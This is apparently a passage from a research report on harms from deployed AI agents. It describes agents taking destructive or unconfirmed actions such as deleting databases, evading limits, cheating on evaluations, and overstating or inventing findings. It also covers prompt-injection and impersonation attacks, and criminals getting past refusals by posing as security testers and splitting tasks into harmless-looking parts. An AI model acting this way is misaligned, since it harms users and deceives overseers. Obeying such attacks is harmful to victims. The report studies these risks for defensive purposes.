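Users extend their agents with components that other people publish, including skills and tool servers. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of job. A tool server is a program that gives the agent new tools, such as one for sending mail, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Because the user chose to install the component, an agent that follows its instructions is doing what the user asked. Training a model to distrust stray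 text therefore does little to protect the user from a malicious component.

ROGUE-AI's results show how much the difference matters. The table gives the share of sessions in which each model caused the reported harm.

| Model | Planted instructions (43 replications) | Malicious or altered components (13 replications) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 62% |
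| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 67% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the planted instructions in all 138 of its sessions, but it caused harm in most sessions with a bad component. GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious skill's installer in three out of three sessions. It also sent mail through a server that secretly added another recipient, again in three out of three sessions.

These high rates are partly due to the components. In two of the replications, a mail server copies every message to the attacker, so an agent causes harm by sending any mail at all. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these two replications measure the component more than the model.

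A component can also turn malicious after the user has inspected and approved it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) cites the package postmark-mcp, whose publisher released 15 clean versions before adding code that stole email.

Other components are harmful from the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security company Ox Security examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Among the tool servers it flagged as suspicious, 22 per cent used prompt injection or misleading tool descriptions, and 16 per cent ran code during installation or loading. Among flagged skills, 26 per cent used prompt injection or misleading descriptions and none ran code at those stages, so a scanner that looks only for harmful code would miss these skills. Ox also reported that 82 per cent of the flagged servers were malicious in the first version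 it observed, so there was no clean version to compare them with. These percentages cover only flagged components, and Ox sells protection against them.

### Impersonating the principal

Many agents take orders through chat or email, where an attacker can pretend to be the user. Shapira and colleagues tested this on six live agents built with OpenClaw, personal assistant software. Each agent had its own virtual computer, lasting memory, and access to an email account and the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The study describes 11 cases of failure.

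In one case, a researcher impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash by copying the owner's Discord display name. Ash detected the deception at first because the account's permanent Discord number did not match the owner's. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the name as genuine. On the impostor's orders, it deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, changed its name and gave the impostor administrative access. Another researcher later used the same trick to have Ash email its whole contact list a false accusation about a named person.

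A slower attack combined persuasion with prompt injection. A researcher suggested that Ash help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. The researcher then added invented holidays with special rules. On one holiday, Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and passed the link to another agent without being asked.

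Some attackers did not impersonate anyone. The agents carried out most harmless-looking requests from strangers. One agent gave a list of 124 emails, most of them other people's, to a researcher who claimed to be short of time. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email, but disclosed it when a researcher asked for the full message.

The agents also resisted some well-known tricks. One refused to spread instructions hidden in encoded text or a picture, and it dismissed more than 14 variations of fake administrator commands. Two others rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the story had been true.

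Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. Their software was at an early stage, and the false owner and the constitution both deceived the same agent, Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5. Other models might have done better. Kodathala tried eight attacks based on the study on 15 models. The models with complete results refused between 38 and 100 per cent of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. Kodathala ran this test to support a proposed authorisation system, so it needs independent replication, but it suggests that more expensive models are not more resistant.

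Kodathala counts seven of the 11 cases as failures to establish who was asking or what that person was allowed to request. Recording the owner's permanent Discord number in the agent's instructions would have helped against the false display name. It would not help on a service without such numbers, or stop an injection that arrives while the agent is working for its real owner.

### Published attacks and new ones

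Attacks that are already public seldom work on current models. Wang and colleagues rebuilt EchoLeak and 11 other published injection attacks on commercial products, and the five models in the table caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. The same models did much worse in the replications with no attacker.

The figure of 2 in 180 somewhat overstates the models' resistance. In 58 of the 166 sessions with a log, the agent never read the planted text. Some of the rebuilt tests also lacked a feature of the original product, such as an interface that automatically loads images in a reply. The researchers revised eight of the attacks and ran them again. Five worked against the older model GPT-4.1-mini, and between none and four worked against each of the current models. The rebuilt EchoLeak attack never worked, and Claude Haiku 4.5 described its planted requests as attacks and refused them.

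Developers can train models on well-known attacks, so new attacks are a harder test. Dziemian and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company Gray Swan or for AI developers, ran a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant an instruction that would make an agent do something harmful without revealing it to the user. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against each of the 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer.

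The competition was in some ways easier for attackers than real conditions would be. Participants could read the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. But the success rates average over every attempt, including clumsy ones, so a skilled attacker would do better than these rates suggest.

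The attacker's skill and persistence greatly affected the results for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers another Gray Swan test, which used only very strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, about nine times the rate in the competition. At least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63 per cent of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.953^100). The lower observed rate suggests that some situations were much harder to attack than others.

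In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on a newer set of 28 scenarios. Anthropic chose 1,130 attacks from the competition, all of which had worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The rate was 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and outsiders have not confirmed it. The attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody had adapted them to Opus 5's weaknesses.

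### Attackers who adapt

Testing a model against a fixed list of attacks can make it look safer than it is. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises after each failure, have easily beaten defences that had stopped every attack in previously reported tests. Anthropic agrees and also tests its models against adaptive attacks. The table shows the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

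| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

*Results with the models' extended reasoning switched on, from Anthropic.*

In the coding test, only 0.56 per cent of all attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but with repeated attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in a third of the scenarios. The attacking program reused what it had learned from attacking earlier models, so attacks developed against Opus 5 itself might have succeeded more often.

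A perfect score can also be short-lived. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that all 200 attempted attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 had failed in a coding test. In Anthropic's coding test that July, 7 per cent of attempted attacks on the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded, and 17 per cent did with extended reasoning switched off. The tests may have differed, but the attacks had probably become stronger.

The zero in the browsing row does not rule out a low rate of vulnerability. If 2 per cent of all such situations were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would still have about a 7 per cent chance of containing no vulnerable ones.

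Anthropic argues that its tests are deliberately harsher than real attacks, because real attackers usually do not know how their target is set up and risk detection with every attempt. This is true of an attack on one company, but an attacker can also put one instruction on a public page and wait for many agents to read it. If the instruction works on 0.2 per cent of 100,000 agents, it succeeds about 200 times.

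Public contests may give a clearer picture. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times and now offers large prizes for successful injections against deployed agent products. Anthropic had not yet held such a contest for Opus 5 when it published its results.

### Can better training end the problem?

The optimistic view is based on how quickly test results have improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes the zero result in the browsing test as a possible turning point. It also notes that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

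Training alone did not achieve that zero. Without extra safeguards, the share of successful attempts in the browsing test fell from 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 3.7 per cent for Opus 5. The remaining attacks failed only when separate programs checked what the model read and which actions it chose. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic found that safeguards also cut the rate for Opus 4.5, from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described a rate of about 1 per cent as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

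Newer models and more training data do not automatically make agents harder to hijack, either. In the same browsing test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 0.9 per cent of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 but in 29.7 per cent against Claude Mythos 5. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain many copies of the same one, and a model that has learned to recognise it may still miss a different one.

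Pessimists argue that no amount of training can make a model certain who wrote the text it reads. This rules out a guarantee, but the failure rate could still become very low. People cannot always recognise a forged letter either, yet companies still do business by post. The comparison is weaker for agents because many copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so an attacker who finds one can exploit it in every copy.

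Making a model more suspicious also makes it more likely to reject legitimate instructions. The two agents that rejected the supposed owner's email also rejected every other proof of identity the sender offered, so an owner who had really lost access could not have regained control. A model that ignored all instructions in documents would be safe from planted text but unable to follow a setup guide.

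Present evidence suggests that training has made successful attacks much rarer but has not ended them. A stronger case that the problem is solved would require a model that resists, for months, skilled attackers who can practise on it. Even that model could do harm if its user installed a malicious add-on, because the user would have told it to trust the attacker's instructions.

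## What can a malicious user do with an agent?

An agent that does what its user wants is dangerous when the user wants to commit a crime. This is the reverse of the principal-agent problem economists usually worry about, in which an agent fails to do what its principal wants. Better planning and closer attention to instructions make an agent more useful to a criminal for the same reasons they make it more useful to an honest business.

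Many remedies for accidents also lose their value when the principal is malicious, because they rely on that person to apply them. A fraudster may review an agent's work and restrict its permissions, but only to make the fraud run smoothly. Other people therefore have to stop the misuse. Developers can train models to refuse harmful requests and can close malicious users' accounts, and potential victims can secure their systems.

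### What delegation changes

A criminal who needs help has traditionally had to recruit people, who want a share of the money and may later talk to the police. An agent can replace some of these people and some of the criminal's own training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes someone with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users differed from low-risk ones in how well they coordinated the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill.

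Delegating to an agent also makes each attempt at a crime cheaper. Suppose a scam brings in $1,000 when it works, and it works once in 100 attempts, so an attempt brings in $10 on average. If each attempt takes $50 worth of a person's time, the scam loses money. If an agent can make the attempt for $2, the average profit is $8 per attempt. An agent half as persuasive as the person, with one success in 200 attempts, would still make $3. A mediocre agent can therefore profit from a crime that would lose money if a skilled person did the work, and the criminal can run many copies of the agent at once.

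Finally, delegating to an agent lets a person cause harm without choosing the harmful act or knowing about it. If someone tells an agent to recover as much money as possible from a list of customers, the agent may lie to them without being told to, and the person may never find out.

### The die-roll experiments

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested whether this distance makes people less honest. It used a standard task in which participants privately watch ten die rolls and report each number, earning one US cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Participants can easily lie to earn a little more.

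In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a machine. Those who delegated used one of three methods. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". Others trained the machine by choosing among example datasets from honest and dishonest reporters. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

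| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing explicit rules | about 75% |
| By choosing training data | about 50% |
| By setting a goal on a dial | about 15% |

A second study let people choose whether to delegate, and those who did cheated at almost the same rates as in the first. People were more likely to cheat the less precisely they had to spell out the lie. The goal dial resembles how people instruct agents today, since they often specify an outcome and leave the method open.

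The results were less alarming when 390 participants wrote their own instructions for a language model and for a human agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, but there was no significant evidence that people asked the machine to cheat more than they asked the person. In a similar experiment on tax, participants had to declare earnings and pay 35 per cent to the Red Cross. On average, they asked machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and people to declare 85.0 per cent.

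The agents' behavior differed far more than the requests they received. Köbis and colleagues recruited other participants to act as the human agents and paid them a bonus for following instructions. The table shows how often each kind of agent obeyed an instruction to cheat as much as possible, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research.

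| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

On the die-roll task, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 per cent of such instructions and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 per cent.

These rates matter more in a scheme that needs several helpers. If a fraud requires five people and each has a 42 per cent chance of agreeing, all five will agree only about 1 per cent of the time (0.42⁵). Five agents that each comply 93 per cent of the time will all comply about 70 per cent of the time. This assumes that each decision is independent, and real accomplices are seldom chosen at random. But it shows how much ordinary people protect society by refusing.

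Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse. Adding a flat ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's message helped more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. They found this discouraging, because somebody would have to write a separate ban for every kind of wrongdoing. A principal who runs the model on their own harness could also leave the ban out.

The experiments are limited because the stakes were a few cents per roll and the models date from 2023 and 2024. A person or model willing to misreport a die roll might still refuse to rob a pensioner. After trying the task both by themselves and by delegating it, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future.

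### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It banned the accounts and notified affected organisations over the following ten days.

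Human operators chose the targets. Agents then mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators stepped in mainly to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic estimates that agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, agents worked on a break-in for one to four hours, while the operators spent two to ten minutes on it. If a four-hour job needs ten minutes of human work, one operator could in principle supervise 24 at once.

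Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The operators got around this by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on their own. In the economic model, the agent usually knows something that the principal does not, but here the principal hid the purpose of the work from the agent.

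The group also could not fully rely on its agent. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic believes this was the first documented cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention at scale. Security researchers outside the company questioned how much the report proved. The report names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other investigators could use to confirm an attack. Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90 per cent figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but the report does not include that data. It also gives no evidence for attributing the campaign to China. Anthropic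 sells AI for cyber defence, so it has a commercial reason to present the threat as serious, though the report also exposes a failure of Anthropic's own safeguards.

Even if the estimate is correct, it measures effort and does not show that the agents could have run the campaign alone. The remaining 10 to 20 per cent of the work included the decisions on which the campaign depended. Most of the hacking tools the report describes were common and freely available, but the harness that connected them to the model was new.

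### Criminal use in 2026

By the following year, organisations other than Anthropic had begun reporting such attacks. Anthropic's own *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and finds that criminals, activists and spies had all adopted GTG-1002's way of working. In most of the hacking cases, agents carried out or coordinated the attack while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

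The best-documented criminal case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of the work. Another intrusion went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic says that such operators often do not understand the systems they are robbing and leave the details to the AI.

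The report also describes smaller attackers. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Another group targeted roughly 50 organisations and stole student data from an education company. Two of its members were undergraduates at a Chinese university, but they were not novices, as one had interned at a security firm.

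Attackers have also begun to steal access to AI. The activist ran agents for a month entirely on keys taken from other customers' accounts. The owner of a stolen key is billed for the attacker's use, and the attack looks like the owner's activity. This weakens one of the developer's main defences, because closing the account punishes a victim and the attacker can switch to another key. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed.

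These are the most striking cases that Anthropic found, and it says that they are not typical misuse. Evidence from others supports the general pattern:

- The FBI warned in November 2026 that criminals had been using ARTEX, a freely available agent framework, since at least August. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the bureau said that it lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once.
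- Switzerland confirmed its first five cyberattacks involving AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, as reported in The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).
- Microsoft linked an agent framework called CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider. The intruder planted hidden access points on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).
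- The security company TrendAI found an operation with 44 agents that had checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses in a short period in October, according to NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online catalogue, gives a rough idea of the trend. By 17 November 2026, it listed 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which the use of AI was stated or credibly suspected. The AI did attack work itself, rather than only assisting a person, in none of the 27 attacks from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16 per cent) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45 per cent). The catalogue counts published reports, so growing interest in the subject may explain part of the rise in numbers. Reporters may also prefer stories about autonomous attacks, which would inflate their share. Only 57 of the 289 attacks had been covered by two or more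 independent publishers.

### Will an agent refuse?

*AgentHarm* (2024) was an early benchmark of how readily agents carry out harmful tasks. Each task takes several tool calls to complete, and the tools are simple imitations so that nobody gets hurt. The benchmark measures whether the agent refuses and, if it agrees, how well it does the task. The second measurement matters because a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's training to refuse) may get the model to comply but make its work worse. Leading models of the time often complied with harmful requests even without a jailbreak.

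Developers now run similar tests before releasing a model. Anthropic tests for malicious use of its coding agent, malicious computer use and automated influence campaigns. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also wrongly refused more legitimate ones. It is hard to get the first change without the second, because a company testing its own defences may request the same kind of server scan as an attacker.

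Refusal tests can be misleading if they present the whole crime at once, which GTG-1002 avoided doing. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) reports that splitting a criminal project into harmless-looking questions produced more help than stating the purpose openly or using a jailbreak. The experiment tested text conversations, not agents. Splitting could work at least as well with an agent, since agents routinely divide a job into small parts and hand them to copies of themselves.

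A determined user can also choose a model that seldom refuses. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor the user, close an account or withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that their safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied after the request was repeated a few times.

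### AISI's cyber ranges

An agent that is willing to help with a cyberattack can do harm only if it is also able to. AISI measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses that an attacker must exploit in sequence. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, imitates industrial equipment.

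In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The exact rates are uncertain with so few attempts, but the results show that an agent can complete a long attack.

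For shorter tasks, AISI estimated in February that the length a leading model could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the tests can no longer measure their limits well.

Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in AISI's tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open-weight models AISI tested, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5 had. A full-length attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with Opus 4.5, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made less progress. At these prices, computing costs would deter few criminals. AISI cautions that the gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match closed models' more recent jump in performance.

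The ranges are easier than real attacks in important ways. Each begins after the attacker has gained access to the network, nobody defends the network, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also announced in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which makes a high score harder to interpret.

Results are more mixed in tests on real products. The security company Irregular had models attack real software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

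### Faster crimes or new ones?

Sceptics argue that agents have so far mostly sped up crimes that people were already committing. Nicholas Butts, who directs AI and cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, told NDTV that attackers still use "easy, reliable paths" that have existed for years, and that AI adds speed and scale once they are inside. He considers states that experiment with AI "still far away from the best humans". Google's November 2026 threat report found that criminals rely on stolen passwords and outdated software, according to ETV Bharat. In the fraud experiment, current language models gave minimal practical help with complex crimes, although open-weight models whose safeguards the researchers had removed gave substantially more.

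*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that tests of capability alone are a poor guide to danger, because an attacker also needs a reason to use the capability and a way to profit from it. The paper predates GTG-1002, and incidents since then have partly answered this objection by showing that attackers do use agents. They have not shown that agents succeed more often than human hackers would have against the same targets.

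In some findings, agents did more than speed up the work. Anthropic reports that the group with the two students used agents to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. Google found a system, exploit_agent, that examined software updates to learn what they had fixed, wrote an attack on the flaw and launched it, with no human involvement in those steps. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google distinguished this from a fully autonomous intrusion, which it did not claim to have seen.

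Agents can put more companies at risk just by speeding up attacks. Companies often take days to install an update, which was less risky when attackers also needed days to exploit the flaw. If an agent needs only hours, the same delay leaves a company exposed. However, Google found that the tools attackers currently use leave recognisable traces in network traffic, which makes them easier to detect. Defenders may lose this advantage, since Anthropic caught a Russian espionage group using agents to rewrite its malicious software whenever security products began to recognise it.

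Current crime statistics are too imprecise to show whether agents have increased losses from cybercrime. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* surveyed 27 estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. An extra $50 billion in losses from agents would be undetectable in figures that differ by a factor of roughly a thousand. A more useful study would compare attacks of one type, such as extortion after data theft, with and without agents, measuring the number of victims per criminal group and the time from break-in to theft.

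## How often do deployed agents cause harm, and how serious is it?

Nobody knows how often deployed agents cause harm. Public records list several hundred incidents, with deleted data the most common harm, but they leave out the far larger number of tasks that ended well. A few studies count ordinary sessions, but they measure how agents behave and rarely what anyone lost. The best-known losses each affected one business or one person, and some of the victims later recovered their data.

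### What the incident records count

Each record defines an incident differently. Kumar and colleagues' Agent Incident Registry covers any well-sourced disclosure about an agent, including security flaws that a researcher demonstrated without hurting anyone. In ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues include only cases in which an action the agent chose caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, whether or not anyone was harmed.

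| Record | Period | Incidents | Incidents with real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | 2022 to early September 2026 | 487 | 184 |
| ROGUE-AI's catalogue | January 2025 to October 2026 | 199 | 72 |
| METR's collection | Started for a risk report on February and March 2026 | 44 | Not scored |

The registry's 184 harmful records include some in which an outsider attacked the AI system itself or a person acted on its output, rather than the agent doing the damage. They also include 43 that involve physical machines that do not use generative AI. Across the whole registry, 336 records involve generative systems in which the agent itself acted, and 81 of those (24 per cent) involve real harm.

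That percentage mostly reflects who publishes reports. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Leaving that site out raises the share involving real harm to 31 per cent, and leaving out the ten most prolific sources raises it to 40 per cent.

Kumar and colleagues decline to draw any conclusion from the registry about whether more autonomous agents are more dangerous, because the types of record differ between levels of autonomy. Real harm occurred in 8 per cent of the records about assistants and in 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous agents. But researchers' demonstrations and security disclosures, which rarely hurt anyone, make up 76 of the 83 records about assistants and only 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents.

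### Which harms dominate

In ROGUE-AI's catalogue, 72 incidents did harm in ordinary use. Of these, 32 were data losses, 10 were disclosures of private data, and 10 were containment breaches, in which an agent escapes the environment meant to confine it. Sixty-two of the 72 involved no attacker.

Most often, the agent acted on the wrong file, database, recipient or amount (23 incidents) or took a drastic step that would normally require a person's confirmation (21). Claude Code, for example, ran a command that removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, a data-science community. Cowork, another Anthropic agent, deleted a folder of photographs that a user's wife had taken. In one disclosure incident, coding agents published companies' internal screenshots under employees' accounts.

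Deletions may dominate partly because they are easy to notice. The owner of a deleted database knows something has gone wrong and can usually find the command that did it, whereas an agent that enters a slightly wrong figure in a customer's account may cause a loss that nobody ever traces. Another reason is that coding agents, which routinely handle databases and files, account for 67 of the 199 incidents.

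The catalogue lists 63 incidents for 2025 and 136 for the first ten months of 2026. Incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59, while those without one rose from 13 to 77, about a sevenfold increase in the monthly rate. Some of the incidents without an attacker came from developers' own tests, which supplied 28 of the 199 incidents overall, so a company can increase the count by publishing more about its testing.

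### How METR scores incidents

METR scores each incident on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). The four tiers on each scale depend on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. An agent in the lowest tier stays within its task. Further up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down.

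The model Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the incidents within each tier. It ranked overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover the truth reliably.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. Some incidents were almost as severe as what an agent would need to do to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which it would run outside its developer's control. METR thinks that keeping such a deployment going against a determined effort to shut it down is well beyond the abilities these agents have shown.

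The collection is a selection of striking cases. Eighteen came from METR's own capability tests, in which it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the ones it thought most interesting. Another 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of these occurred in real use. Two came from companies that shared them anonymously. Twenty-one of the 24 public cases came from Anthropic's system cards, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others. An Anthropic model also did part of the grading.

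An agent that secretly cheats in a test can score high on both scales without causing any loss. The collection would exclude even an agent that wipes a company's database, if it did so through an honest misreading. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has a separate scale for loss of control, which also grades how agents escaped their limits. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents from that summer at Level 2. In one, a Claude agent used social engineering (manipulating people to gain access) during a cyber test that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted.

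After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called on AI companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to lead or review these investigations, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### Why these counts are not rates

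A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents carried out. Without one, a growing number of incidents is compatible with agents becoming safer. The figures in this table are invented:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that agents carry out | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Tasks that end in harm | 100 | 200 |
| Harm per 10,000 tasks | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of harmful tasks that become public | 5% | 10% |
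| Incidents in the public record | 5 | 20 |

In an invented example, people use agents four times as much, but each task is half as likely to end in harm, so harmful tasks double. The public record quadruples because journalists and users have also become more interested in the subject. With different figures, the record could just as easily hide a rising risk. If use stayed the same, harm per task doubled and the share of incidents that became public fell by half, the record would stay flat.

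Reporters probably miss most incidents. In a 2026 study that Wang and colleagues cite, Hasan and Biswas searched 16,586 problem reports about coding tools and identified 547 operational safety failures. That is about eight times the number of coding incidents in ROGUE-AI's catalogue, although the two counts use different definitions. METR warns that companies may not have noticed or disclosed much more severe incidents.

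The main public databases also overlap little. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang et al.) compared 20 incidents from one repository with 16 from another, all with "agent" in the title. Only six appeared in both, so the two lists together held 30 different incidents.

Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. The same method gives a total of roughly 20 × 16 ÷ 6 ≈ 53 incidents if each repository drew at random from the same pool. The samples are not random, because both repositories rely on press reports. Both are likely to include the incidents that journalists cover and miss those they ignore, so the true total could be much larger. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about their own sources and do not try to estimate how many incidents they missed.

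Some reports blame an agent for something that people did. Tom's Hardware reported that an unsupervised AI agent had deleted the whole edit of a television show weeks before its release, but the Swedish broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident reports and found that the original sources contradicted two of them, including the one about the television show. They could not confirm 7 more and corrected 76, usually because a number, date or model name was wrong.

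Outright false attribution therefore seems rare among catalogued reports, but details are often wrong. Assigning causes is also partly a matter of judgement. A second AI model, which classified the 72 harmful incidents without access to the original labels, assigned the same cause to 55.

These records also can't be used to rank companies. Anthropic's products were involved in 53 of the 199 incidents, OpenAI's in 50, and Microsoft's in 11. Wang and colleagues think these differences reflect the size of each company's user base and how open the company is. The Anthropic and OpenAI totals also include incidents from each company's own tests.

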